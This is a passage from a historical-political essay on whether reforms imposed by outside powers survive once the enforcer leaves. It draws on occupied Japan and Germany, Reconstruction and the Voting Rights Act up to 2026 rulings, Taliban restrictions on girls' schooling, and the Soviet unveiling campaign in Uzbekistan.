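Otsuka's *Japanese Women's Legislative and Administrative Reforms in the Postwar Era* rejects the view that women's suffrage was MacArthur's gift to Japanese women, as many people remember it, because women had campaigned for the vote long before the war. An occupation-period article in MITH's online archive *Occupied Japan 1945* attributes suffrage to an Allied directive rather than to women's own efforts.

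Ichikawa Fusae was one of the leaders of Japan's women's suffrage movement from the 1920s. In 1931 the lower house passed a bill to let women vote in local elections, but the House of Peers defeated it, and the movement lost ground as the army gained power. Ichikawa resumed campaigning in September 1945. According to MITH, Washington's planners had made almost no provision for women. MacArthur and his aides seemed unaware of the earlier campaign.

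On 11 October MacArthur put the emancipation of women first on a list of reforms he gave Shidehara. EBSCO points out that this was a suggestion, not an order. Horikiri Zenjiro, the home minister, later said that the cabinet had agreed to women's suffrage before the meeting. Parliament passed the suffrage law in December, and voters elected 39 women the following April.

If Horikiri was right, the Americans' request did not cause the law. But Shidehara's cabinet had been in office for only a few days, and he owed his position to defeat and occupation. Ichikawa's campaign had made suffrage an obvious reform to adopt, and the occupation had produced a government willing to adopt it in 1945. The Americans nonetheless barred her from public life in March 1947, on what the Ramon Magsaysay Award Foundation's *Ichikawa, Fusaye* calls a false accusation of militarism, and she was not cleared until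 October 1950.

### Land reform

Before the war, tenants worked almost half of Japan's farmland and often paid about half their rice crop as rent. According to Ouchi, in *The Japanese Land Reform*, the share of land under tenancy had fallen to around 10% by 1950, and the share of farmers who owned all their land had risen from 30% to 62%.

Japanese officials had been preparing for land reform for years before the occupation. The agriculture ministry ran schemes to help tenants buy their land, and Noda (2005), in *The historical basis of the agricultural land reform in Japan*, finds that the scheme begun in 1943 was about as large as the first postwar reform. The wartime government needed food and had come to see landlords as an obstacle to growing it. By the end of the war, officials, parliament and the main farming association had agreed to end the rights of absentee landlords. Noda adds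 that land reform was the only postwar reform law the Japanese government wrote before the Americans ordered it to.

In November 1945 the agriculture minister, Matsumura Kenzo, proposed making landlords sell any land they owned above a certain limit. According to newspaper articles in Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *Press translations [Japan]. Economic Series 0042* (1945), Matsumura first wanted an average limit of 1.5 chobu (a chobu is about a hectare), his officials preferred three, and the cabinet raised it to five. One newspaper complained that many of the ministers listened to landowners but not to tenants.

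MacArthur issued a directive on 9 December demanding a broader programme. The British Commonwealth's representative on an Allied advisory council then proposed that resident landlords in most of the country be allowed to keep no more than one chobu of rented land, and the Americans adopted this limit. The final law of October 1946 also made absentee landlords sell all their rented land. The government bought 1.74 million hectares, according to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, by Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries.

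Inflation made the land almost free for Japanese tenants. The government had fixed land prices in 1945, when 150 kilograms of rice cost 150 yen. By 1950 the same amount cost more than 6,200 yen, so a tenant could buy an average rice field for about 5% of one year's harvest. Landlords sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in the 1950s.

Land reform may not have made farming more productive. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, attributes the growth after the war to other causes, and *The Fable of Land Reform* argues that the reform slowed productivity growth. If they are right, the reform survived because millions of farming families now owned land and could vote to protect it, not because it made the country richer.

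### What Japan undid after 1952

The Americans began to reverse some of their reforms in 1947, when they came to see Japan mainly as an ally against the Soviet Union. Japanese governments went further after the occupation ended in April 1952.

| Reform | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Removal of some 200,000 people from public life | Nearly all were free to return by 1952. Kishi Nobusuke, once a war crimes suspect, became prime minister in 1957 |
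| Local control of the police | Parliament restored much of the central control in 1954 |
| Elected school boards | Appointed boards replaced them in 1956 |
| Breaking up the big business groups | Parliament relaxed the competition law in 1953, and many firms regrouped |
| Disarmament | Japan created the Self-Defense Forces in 1954 |
| The constitution | Kept, with no amendment in its first 75 years |
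| Votes for women | Kept |
| Land reform | Kept, although former landlords received some extra compensation in 1965 |

Japan's ruling conservatives wanted to amend the constitution, but this required a two-thirds vote in each house and a referendum. Their opponents usually held at least a third of the seats, and many voters were attached to the clause renouncing war.

### Edelstein and the shared threat

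Edelstein examined 24 completed or long-running occupations since 1815. He classed seven as successes, four as mixed and 13 as failures. Long occupations are the most likely to succeed, but they also make the local population resentful and the occupier impatient. He thinks three things can give an occupier more time: a population that needs help with rebuilding, an outside threat that both sides fear, and a believable promise to leave.

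His results for the second factor are the most striking:

| Threat to the occupied territory | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outside threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Mainly internal threat | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| No shared threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |

John McCloy, who headed the American administration in West Germany from 1949, recalled that Americans could "do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet army was close by, but met more criticism elsewhere. Yoshida Shigeru, Japan's prime minister for most of the occupation, disliked many of the reforms but was grateful that the Americans had kept the Soviet army out.

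The table is less relevant to moral reform than it looks because Edelstein defines success as securing the occupier's interests at an acceptable cost. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success, since the country stayed in the communist bloc. All six successes with a shared threat also followed the same war, so the threat's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other things those countries had in common. Edelstein also judged both the causes and the outcomes himself, knowing how each case had ended.

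Fear of the Soviet Union helped the Americans stay welcome, but it did not turn Germans against Nazism. In the *OMGUS Survey on the Choice between National Socialism and Communism* (German History in Documents and Images), the share of Germans who would choose Nazism over communism rose from about 15% in 1946 to 40% in February 1949. The Soviet threat was also the main reason the Americans gave up on denazification and let Japan's wartime leaders return.

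### Other explanations

Total defeat discredited the old leaders in both countries. After the First World War, many Germans believed that traitors at home had cheated an unbeaten army of victory, but the defeat of 1945 made such a belief impossible. Earlier parliamentary experience gave the new democracies politicians and parties to start from. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until 1933, and Japan had held elections in which all adult men could vote since 1928. But this experience did not guarantee that democracy would last, since the Weimar Republic had survived only 14 years.

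Economic growth probably did more to win people over. West Germany's economy grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s and Japan's by even more. The German polls fit this explanation well, since approval of present conditions rose with wages. The Weimar Republic, by contrast, had gone through hyperinflation and then mass unemployment.

American troops also stayed in both countries for more than seventy years after independence. Anyone planning a coup had to consider how those troops would react. But their presence did not stop Japan from recentralising its police or West Germany from rehiring Nazi officials, and Washington wanted both countries to rearm. Still, because the troops never left, neither country is a clear test of whether imposed reforms last after the enforcer leaves.

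Differences in who gained from each reform can explain why Japan's land reform lasted and its elected school boards did not, whereas defeat, economic growth, the Soviet threat and the American bases affected all the reforms alike. Women, who had gained the vote, were half the electorate, and former tenants, who had gained land, were a large part of the rural vote that kept the conservatives in power. Bernier argues that turning tenants into conservative property owners was one of the aims of land reform. The purges, by contrast, gave hardly anyone land or a vote, and the people they had removed badly wanted to return.

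### East Germany

East Germany had suffered the same defeat as West Germany, had the same memories of the Weimar Republic, and had even more foreign troops for its size. The Soviet Union removed former Nazis from the courts and schools more thoroughly than the Western Allies did. In 1945 the authorities in its zone also seized all estates of more than 100 hectares and gave much of the land to about half a million people.

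But East Germany's communist government soon took back most of what these people had gained. By 1960 it had pushed nearly all farmers into collective farms. Soviet troops put down an uprising in 1953, and at least 2.7 million people left between the state's founding in 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made clear in 1989 that his troops would not intervene again, communist rule collapsed within months.

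The comparison with East Germany is imperfect because the Soviet Union also took heavy reparations and never allowed free elections there. Even so, total defeat, democratic experience and foreign troops were not enough to make an imposed system last. West Germans had much better reasons to keep their system because they could vote against their government and were getting richer.

### Which view do these cases support?

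There is a very strong case for crediting outside force with starting the reforms. German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed, and there is little reason to think that other Germans would have overthrown him soon. In Japan, the government's committee wanted to keep the emperor sovereign, so a constitution based on popular sovereignty would probably have taken much longer without MacArthur.

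The alliance view explains Japanese land reform better. The ministry had the plan, and the Americans removed the ministers' power to weaken it. Without the occupation, Japan would probably still have reformed land ownership, but with a limit closer to five chobu than to one. Women's suffrage also had an organised movement behind it, although the Americans hardly noticed that movement.

The reform-from-within view is most persuasive about what Germans came to believe. The Allies could ban the Nazi party, but it took a German prosecutor and German judges to make the country examine Auschwitz twenty years later. But both countries kept their free institutions even though few Germans or Japanese had fought for them, which counts against Mill's prediction. Within a generation, most people in both countries had good reasons to defend those institutions.

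## Reconstruction in the American South

The American South shows how imposed reforms fare without an enforcer, unlike West Germany and Japan, where American troops stayed long after the occupations ended. After the Civil War of 1861–65, the federal government tried to make four million freed slaves citizens with equal rights, a policy called Reconstruction. In 1867 Congress gave Black men in the defeated states the vote and used the army to protect it. The army had largely stopped protecting it by 1877, and by the early 1900s hardly any Black Southerners could vote. The federal government began enforcing the right again in 1965, but the Supreme Court has been weakening that enforcement since 2013.

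### Was the federal government an outsider?

In 1867 the federal government's relationship to the South was much like a colonial government's relationship to a colony. Congress had refused to seat members from ten Southern states, so the politicians who put those states under army rule answered almost entirely to voters elsewhere. *Was freedom road a dead end?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2026) treats the new institutions as "imposed from outside".

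But the freed people were Southerners too. Black people made up about a third of the region's population, and Frieden and colleagues stress that a large part of the local population strongly favoured the reforms. Many poorer white farmers had also opposed secession, and some had fought for the Union. Calling Reconstruction a foreign imposition treats the white supporters of the Confederacy as the whole of Southern society. McMahan objected to Walzer's rule against intervention for much the same reason.

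The force therefore came from outside the South, while much of the demand for reform came from inside. According to the alliance view, this combination should have worked well.

Reconstruction was weakened because white Southerners, unlike people under foreign occupation, could help choose the government that was supposed to restrain them. Once a Southern state met Congress's terms, it regained its seats in Congress and its votes for president. Japanese landlords had no vote in the American government that occupied Japan under General MacArthur.

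### How enforcement worked

President Andrew Johnson, who took office after Abraham Lincoln's assassination in 1865, let white Southerners form new state governments. Several quickly passed Black Codes, laws that pushed freed people into yearly labour contracts and let sheriffs hire out those without jobs. The codes are good evidence of what Southern legislatures would have done if nobody had stopped them.

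Congress took over Reconstruction in March 1867 and divided ten Southern states into five military districts, each under a general. According to *The Fifteenth Amendment in Flesh and Blood*, a history of Black members of Congress, each state had to write a new constitution at a convention of Black and white delegates, guarantee Black men the vote, and ratify the Fourteenth Amendment, which promised everyone equal protection of the law.

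Army officers registered the voters, including more than 700,000 Black men. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity, counts 258 Black men among the 1,027 delegates to the state constitutional conventions and reports that they were a majority in South Carolina. The Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency with about 900 agents at its height, set up schools and helped freed people enforce their labour contracts.

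In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. The Ku Klux Klan, a white terrorist group, was already attacking Black voters and officials. Congress responded with the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871, which made such attacks federal crimes, and the new Department of Justice prosecuted Klansmen. In nine counties of South Carolina, President Ulysses Grant suspended the right to challenge an arrest in court, and troops arrested hundreds of suspects. These measures had broken the Klan by 1872.

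Northern politicians pursued Reconstruction for party advantage as well as principle. *Let Our Ballots Secure What Our Bullets Have Won*, a study of Union veterans and Reconstruction, notes that most scholars emphasise the party motive. Republicans feared that white Southerners would return to Congress and put the Democrats in power, and Black Southerners were likely to vote Republican.

### What enforcement achieved

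*Do Black Politicians Matter?* (Logan 2018) counts more than 1,300 Black officeholders in the South between 1866 and 1880, from school board members to a governor. There had been almost none before the Civil War.

Logan looked at county taxes to find out whether these officials changed policy. Simply comparing counties could mislead, because those that elected Black officials may have wanted higher taxes anyway. He therefore estimated the officials' effect using the number of free Black people in each county in 1860, before the war. This group later supplied far more than its share of Black officials, but its members had been unable to vote for decades, so their numbers should have affected taxes in 1870 only through the officials they supplied. This is an assumption, though Logan checked that their numbers were unrelated to later vote shares and registration.

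Logan (2020) reports in *Black Officeholders and Spending on Public Goods* that, by this method, each additional Black politician raised county tax revenue by more than $0.20 per person, which was more than a labourer earned in an hour. The simple comparison gives only $0.09.

Black politicians broadly agreed that taxes should fund public schools and fall heavily enough on idle land to make large owners sell it. The land policy did not break up the big estates, and counties with higher taxes in 1870 had fewer farms in 1880. But each extra dollar of tax per person raised the share of rented farms run by tenants by about 4%. Tenants usually had more independence than sharecroppers, who worked an owner's land in return for part of the crop, so Logan thinks the taxes strengthened Black farmers' bargaining position with landowners.

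The schools policy worked better. Where there were more Black politicians, more children of both races enrolled in school. Logan's estimates imply that the additional white pupils outnumbered the additional Black pupils by more than three to one. He also finds that exposure to Black politicians narrowed the literacy gap between Black and white men by more than 7%.

All of this depended on whether Black men could vote safely. In *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso (2021) compared the locations of army garrisons with the places that elected Black delegates and state legislators. They found that troops increased Black representation, especially where the Freedmen's Bureau was also active.

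Jensen explains the study's design in *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, a Broadstreet blog post. The data cover 1868 to 1878, when voters elected more than a thousand Black candidates to the conventions and legislatures. The researchers took the median monthly number of troops in each place for each two-year electoral cycle. The army never had enough men to protect a rural population spread over a large area, and Congress kept shrinking the force, so the number of posts fell from about 200 in 1871 to 70 by 1876. Most posts closed for lack of men, not because of local politics, so the closures are fairly close to an experiment. But the army chose which posts to close first, and it may have kept soldiers where it expected trouble.

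A Freedmen's Bureau official made the same point less formally, saying that "the wrongs increase just in proportion to the distance from the United States authorities".

### How enforcement ended

Louisiana had two rival governments after its 1872 election. In April 1873 Black men occupied the courthouse at Colfax, in central Louisiana, to defend the Republican claimants to local office. On Easter Sunday a white force set fire to the building and killed at least 60 Black men, and perhaps 150, many of them after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors charged nearly a hundred attackers but convicted only three.

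The Supreme Court overturned even these convictions in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876). It held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained state governments, not private individuals, so punishing the killers was mainly a matter for Louisiana, which had no intention of doing so. The Court struck down parts of the Enforcement Act of 1870 the same day in *United States v. Reese*. In 1883 it struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which had banned racial discrimination in hotels, theatres and trains.

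Attackers used this kind of violence to seek political control. Logan reports that a third of the race riots of 1873 took place in the week before a local election, and that attackers targeted more than 10% of Black officials. The likelihood of an attack rose by more than 25% for each additional dollar of county tax per person. White Southerners who resisted Reconstruction opposed both Black officials' holding power and what they did with it.

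Northern voters were losing interest in Reconstruction. A financial panic in 1873 led to a long depression, and the Democrats won control of the House in 1874. When Mississippi's Republican governor asked for troops before the state election of 1875, Grant complained that the public were "tired out with these annual autumnal outbreaks" and did not send them. The Democrats won that election through intimidation.

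The presidential election of 1876 depended on disputed returns from Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. Congress awarded it to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, who soon ordered the last soldiers guarding the Republican governments in Louisiana and South Carolina back to their barracks, and both governments collapsed. Historians still argue about whether the two parties made an explicit bargain, but 1877 was the end of a long withdrawal, and most of the army posts had already closed.

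The occupation may have caused some of the later violence. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) reports that research by Stewart and Kitchens linked federal deployments to a 20% to 75% increase in lynchings of Black people by white mobs. Political Science Now's *Black Troops and White Backlash* describes a study suggesting that white supremacists used the memory of garrisons with Black soldiers to justify violence for decades.

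These correlations are hard to interpret because larger garrisons went to counties with larger Black populations, Frieden and colleagues find, and white supremacists had more to gain from terror there. The troops reduced violence while they were present. *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation* (Chacon and Jensen 2019) found fewer political murders in occupied counties. Together, the evidence suggests that the more dangerous mistake was to anger white Southerners and then withdraw the troops.

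### Disenfranchisement after 1890

Many Black men were still voting in the 1890s, after soldiers had stopped protecting them and despite fraud and intimidation, and the Republican Party still had some reason to help them. In July 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of congressional elections, but Southern Democrats and a few Western Republicans blocked it in the Senate. Later in 1890 a convention in Mississippi adopted a constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test. Neither rule mentioned race, which allowed the state to get around the Fifteenth Amendment.

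Other Southern states followed over the next two decades. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required voters to prove they could read or owned property, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867. Almost no Black man could claim this exemption. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904.

White Democrats had regained control of every Southern state by 1877 and kept it in most of them, but they mostly waited until Congress looked unlikely to intervene before writing disenfranchisement into their state constitutions. This timing gives some support to the outside-force view, because even a weak threat of federal action seems to have given Black voters some protection.

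Disenfranchisement then made federal action even less likely. With few Black votes left to win in the South, the Republicans had little to gain from defending Black voting rights. The end of slavery had also increased the South's share of seats in Congress, because the Constitution had counted a slave as three-fifths of a person and now counted every resident in full. White Southern voters filled all the additional seats. For decades Southern senators blocked federal laws against lynching.

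### What was lost and what held

The political gains nearly disappeared. George White of North Carolina left Congress in 1901, and the South elected no other Black member until 1972. The taxes that Black officials had raised fell even sooner. According to Logan, average revenue in counties that had elected a Black politician fell from $1.56 per person in 1870 to $0.89 in 1880, while it barely changed in other counties. States later cut funding for Black schools.

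Legal slavery never returned after the Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, abolished it. Repealing the amendment would have required the consent of many Northern states, and planters had less reason to want slavery back because they could obtain cheap labour from sharecroppers who had no vote and no other land to farm. Taking the vote from Black Southerners was far easier than restoring slavery, and most Northerners tolerated it.

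Some economic gains also lasted after the enforcers left. Frieden and colleagues found that in 1900, Black Southerners were more likely to own farms in places where more soldiers had served. An increase of about 80 soldiers in the average garrison was associated with an increase of 2.3 percentage points in the share of Black farmers who owned their land. Counties where more Black children attended school in 1870 had more Black men in skilled and professional jobs 40 years later.

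The correlations do not prove that soldiers caused these differences, since the army did not place its garrisons at random. But the pattern makes sense, because white officials could remove a man from the voting register much more easily than they could take away his ability to read. The gains were smaller in cotton districts, where the old planter families kept most of the land.

Forced labour survived, partly through convict leasing. The Thirteenth Amendment allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, and Southern states leased prisoners to mines, railways and plantations. Most were Black, and many had been convicted only of vagrancy or other petty offences. A company that leased convicts had less reason to keep them alive than a slave owner did, because it could replace a dead man at little cost. In Mississippi, about one in six of the state's Black convicts died in 1882. Alabama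 was the last state to stop leasing, in 1928.

The other form was peonage, in which a man had to keep working for an employer until he had paid off a debt. An employer might pay a labourer's court fine, then use the sheriff to bring him back if he ran away. Congress had outlawed peonage in 1867, and in 1911 the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that treated leaving a job in debt as evidence of fraud. But federal prosecutors seldom pursued employers until December 1941, when the Justice Department told them to take such cases more seriously, partly because it feared enemy propaganda.

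Convict leasing and peonage only partly restored slavery. No one could sell or inherit a peon's children, and most Black Southerners were neither convicts nor peons. But both practices frightened many others into staying with bad employers.

### The second enforcement

For about 70 years, Black Southerners had a constitutional right to vote that the federal government hardly enforced. Two changes then made enforcement more likely. Millions of Black people moved to Northern and Western cities, where they could vote and both parties wanted their support. In the South, Black churches, students and lawyers built a movement that local officials could no longer suppress quietly.

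The lawyers had some success on their own. In 1944 they persuaded the Supreme Court to outlaw the white primary, which had kept Black voters out of the only elections that mattered in a one-party region. Black registration across the South rose from about 3% of adults in 1940 to more than 40% in 1964, but remained very low where officials were most determined to prevent it.

About half the people in the county around Selma, Alabama, were Black, but only about 2% of its Black adults had managed to register to vote. On 7 March 1965 state troopers and mounted deputies beat people who were trying to march from Selma to the state capital to demand the vote, and television stations showed the film that evening. President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights bill eight days later and signed it on 6 August.

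This is the boomerang pattern within a single country, with Congress and Northern voters taking the place of foreign allies. The organisers chose Selma partly because they expected its sheriff to be violent in front of the cameras.

The Voting Rights Act worked differently from the laws of the 1870s, which punished offenders after an election. Its strictest provisions covered states and counties that had used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of all adults had registered or voted in 1964. The act suspended the tests there and let the government send federal officials to register voters. Under Section 5, these places also needed federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule. This kept counties from creating a new obstacle each time a court struck down the old one.

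The US Commission on Civil Rights published these figures in 1968:

| State | Black adults registered before the act | By 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| South Carolina | 37.3% | 51.2% |
| Virginia | 38.3% | 55.6% |

The act did not cause all of these increases. Registration also rose in Arkansas, which the strictest provisions did not cover, from about 40% to 63%, partly because the state had abolished its poll tax. North Carolina allows a better comparison because the provisions covered only some of its counties. The political scientist Adriane Fresh (2018) estimated that coverage there raised Black registration by 14 to 19 percentage points. Mississippi's rise of 53 points in about two years is much harder to explain without federal force, because campaigners had tried for years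 to register voters there and had met with arrests, bombings and murder.

*The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States* regards the two Reconstructions as the main exceptions to a pattern in which American military power harmed democracy at home. Soldiers played a smaller role in the second. Presidents sent them to enforce desegregation at Little Rock in 1957 and the University of Mississippi in 1962, but after 1965 the government relied mainly on lawyers and registrars. These cost much less than garrisons, which may help explain why enforcement lasted much longer the second time.

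### The weakening of the Voting Rights Act

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed preclearance. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, argued that Congress could not treat states differently based on 40-year-old data. He noted that Mississippi's Black voter registration rate had overtaken its white rate by 2004. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that preclearance had produced much of this progress, and that dropping it was like throwing away an umbrella in the rain because you are dry.

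Roberts thought equal access to the ballot could now survive without special supervision, while Ginsburg expected discrimination to return. Kyle Raze (2022) found little sign that the decision had widened the gap between Black and white turnout, but Kevin Morris and Michael Miller (2024) found that it had. Either way, there has been no collapse like the one in Louisiana after 1896.

Without preclearance, voters relied more on Section 2 of the act, which applies nationwide but requires them to sue. Congress had amended it in 1982 so that they could win by showing that a rule had discriminatory results, without proving that lawmakers intended to discriminate. In 2021 the Court made Section 2 harder to use against voting procedures, but in 2023 it surprised many observers by upholding its use against Alabama's congressional map.

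The Supreme Court took a different course in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026. About 30% of Louisiana's people are Black, but its 2022 map gave them a majority in only one of six congressional districts. After Black voters sued, the state drew a second majority-Black district. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reports that a group describing themselves as "non-African-American voters" then challenged the new map, with the Trump administration's support. The Court ruled in their favor by six votes to three.

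CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down Louisiana congressional map, narrowing Voting Rights Act* reports that voters who challenge a map must now produce evidence supporting a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, held that this requirement followed from the text of Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act and from the limited power the Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress. He concluded that Louisiana had no good enough reason to sort voters by race, because the act had not required a second district. Justice Elena Kagan answered that discriminatory motive is "well-nigh impossible" to prove, and that Section 2 was now "all but dead-letter".

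Almost immediately after the decision, Louisiana's governor suspended the state's U.S. House primaries and urged legislators to draw a new map. KPEL's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Louisiana’s Congressional Map in 6-3 Voting Rights Ruling* (2026) lists pending cases in Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi and North Dakota to which the stricter test now applies. Black voters in Mississippi had already won a case over state supreme court districts, which should have led to special elections. Bedillion's *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (2026) reports that the *Callais* ruling wiped out that victory.

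Karlan (2026), in *Bang, Bang, Bang*, regards the *Callais* decision as a threat to a pillar of the "Second Reconstruction", a common name for the civil rights reforms of the 1960s. As in *Cruikshank*, the Supreme Court limited what the rest of the federal government could do for Black Southerners. But the loss so far is much smaller than it was in the 1890s. Black Southerners can still register and vote in large numbers, and they now have elected officials and organisations of their own to defend that right. The ruling mainly threatens the districts where they have enough votes to decide who wins.

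## What happens when the outside enforcer leaves

An imposed reform can lose its enforcer in three ways. The enforcer may withdraw, as the United States did from Afghanistan in 2021. It may keep its power but lose interest, as Northern voters did with Reconstruction. Or it may restore the practice itself, as France did with colonial slavery in 1802.

If the enforcer withdraws, the reform's defenders face only their local opponents. If it loses interest, it may leave its laws in place, and later campaigners can demand that they be enforced. The reform is usually in the most danger when the enforcer turns against it, because the defenders then have to beat the power that used to protect them.

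### Girls' schools in Afghanistan

The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 because the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, had sheltered the planners of the September 11 attacks. The new government and its foreign backers then made girls' schooling, which the Taliban had banned, one of their main causes.

The ban had hit the cities hard. Social Watch (2012) reports that the gross enrolment ratio for girls in Kabul (girls enrolled as a percentage of school-age girls) fell from 32% in 1995 to 6.4% in 1999. But Kazemi and Clark, in *Who gets to go to school?*, explain that the Taliban never fully enforced the ban, and that some Taliban ministers sent their daughters to home schools. In Malestan, a rural district, women teachers went on hunger strike outside the governor's office, and he reportedly told them to reopen their schools and not to tell anyone.

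Afghan women were already running schools before American troops arrived, and foreign charities paid for many of these schools. The Independent quotes an estimate that in some areas this support raised the share of children at school from 5% to 40%, a third of them girls.

After 2001, the number of girls in primary school in Afghanistan rose from almost zero to 2.5 million in 2018, according to Giannini's *Keep education going in Afghanistan* (2021). Associated Press' *2.4 million Afghan girls shut out of secondary school during 5 years* (2026) reports that nearly a million girls were in secondary school by 2021. But foreign aid still covered half the education budget, and half of primary-age children were not enrolled.

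Afghan villagers also defended the schools. In 2006 the Taliban, by then insurgents, ordered their men to warn teachers who worked for the government, then beat them, and finally kill them if they did not stop. Kazemi and Clark write that the attacks provoked civilian resistance in many places, and that the Taliban dropped the order to attack schools in 2009. Their resistance is some of the best evidence that Afghans themselves supported schooling and that it was not just a donor project.

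The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 and then closed girls' education in stages. The United States Institute of Peace's list, *Tracking the Taliban's (Mis)Treatment of Women*, dates most of the steps up to 2023. KabulNow's *UNESCO* (2026) mentions the later closure of medical institutes, and Arab News' *Half of Afghan women rarely leave home as Taliban restrictions deepen* (2026) describes this year's changes to the law.

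| Date | What the Taliban did |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Reopened secondary schools for boys only |
| March 2022 | Announced that girls' secondary schools would reopen, then cancelled the plan a week later |
| October 2022 | Barred women from degrees in subjects such as engineering, agriculture and journalism |
| December 2022 | Banned women from universities, older girls from private courses, and women from working for international charities |
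| June 2023 | Banned foreign charities from running education programmes |
| December 2024 | Closed medical institutes to women |
| 2026 | Abolished the equality of men and women before the law |

Not all local officials obeyed immediately. For most of 2022, girls' secondary schools stayed fully open in five of the country's 34 provinces and partly open in seven more (UN Women, 2023).

UNICEF (2026) estimates that the ban has denied more than 2.6 million girls a secondary education, while UNESCO gives 2.4 million. Education News' *Five years shut out* (2026) explains that UNICEF counts every girl who has missed secondary school at some point since 2021, while UNESCO counts those excluded in 2026. Both figures probably overstate the ban's own effect, since many girls did not reach secondary school under the old government either.

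Primary schooling for girls survived. The Taliban banned it in the 1990s but now allow it up to sixth grade. Peltier's *Inside Afghanistan's secret schools for girls isolated under Taliban rule* cites UN figures showing that girls' primary enrolment rose from 78% in 2021 to 87% in 2024, mainly because the end of the war made the journey to school safer. These figures may overstate the rise. According to the latest UN report, summarised in NDTV's *Afghanistan In 2026* (2026), roughly 53% of primary-age children are outside formal general education. Enrolment also includes some older girls who failed sixth grade on purpose so that they could stay in school.

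Secret schools have also reappeared. Peltier describes one behind a hidden passage in an ordinary primary school. At another, hundreds of girls study in person by day and online at night with volunteer tutors from as far away as Hong Kong. Many Taliban officials tolerate the schools, and one principal teaches the sons of intelligence officers for free to stay on good terms with them. Rukhshana Media interviewed a woman who attended a secret school in the 1990s and now runs one. But secret schools reach only a tiny fraction of girls, and the number of legal community-based classes has fallen from nearly 30,000 in 2023 to about 5,300, according to EdexLive's *Afghanistan's education system faces widening access gaps*.

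Girls' secondary education collapsed despite broad public demand for it. In a 2025 survey that NDTV cites, 92% of Afghans called it important, with strong support among men and in the countryside. People can easily give a UN interviewer that answer without meaning it, but the parents who risk sending their daughters to secret schools evidently do mean it. The ban comes from the Taliban's leader in Kandahar, Hibatullah Akhundzada, and Peltier reports that many of his officials privately oppose it.

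The Afghan army collapsed within days in August 2021, after more than 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died fighting the Taliban over the previous two decades. Mill would have taken the collapse as proof that the people lacked the determination to defend what foreigners had given them, but those deaths make that judgment too harsh. The army relied on American aircraft, mechanics and pay, and many soldiers saw little reason to die for a corrupt government that its main ally was leaving. The teachers and parents who cared most about girls' schools had no armed force of their own.

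### Amanullah's reforms

Foreign backing cannot fully explain why reforms failed in Afghanistan, because an Afghan king had already failed with similar ones. Amanullah, who won full independence from Britain in 1919, opened schools for girls, encouraged women to unveil and tried to put religious schools under government control. He also raised taxes, conscripted young men and neglected his army's pay. Tribes in the east rebelled in November 1928. A second rebel force, led by a former soldier known as Habibullah Kalakani, took Kabul in January 1929, and Amanullah fled.

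Habibullah closed the modern schools. Nadir Khan, who overthrew him later in 1929, reopened some of them but was careful not to provoke the clergy. Kazemi and Clark quote figures showing that the number of teachers in modern schools fell from 165 in 1929 to 53 in 1930. Girls' schools did not reopen until 1943.

In 1959 the Afghan government tried again. The prime minister, Mohammed Daoud, had his ministers' wives appear unveiled at a public celebration. He left the choice to each family, jailed the clerics who protested and sent troops to put down a riot in Kandahar. By then he had a large army with Soviet weapons, and urban families had been sending girls to school for 16 years. The reform lasted in the cities until the wars that began in the late 1970s. Both attempts came from Afghan rulers, so local leadership was not enough to make a reform last. Daoud also had more supporters and a much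 better army than Amanullah.

### Unveiling in Soviet Central Asia

On 8 March 1927 the Communist Party in Uzbekistan, then part of the Soviet Union, began a campaign it called the *hujum*, or assault. The main target was the *paranji*, a heavy women's robe that covered the head and body and was worn with a horsehair veil across the face. The historian Shoshana Keller writes that the party's women's section led the campaign, and that women threw off their veils at public demonstrations. The party also attacked child marriage, bride abduction and bride price.

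Many men responded with violence. Husbands, relatives and neighbours killed women who had unveiled, and historians' estimates of the deaths in 1927–29 run to 2,000 or more. Many other women put their veils back on. In *Report on Terror in the Villages of Uzbekistan*, Diakov (1928) told the Soviet authorities that political murders had risen 60% from 1927 to 1928. That category probably included attacks on officials as well as on unveiled women. He attributed a slight fall in mass violence to the party's decision to break off the women's campaign.

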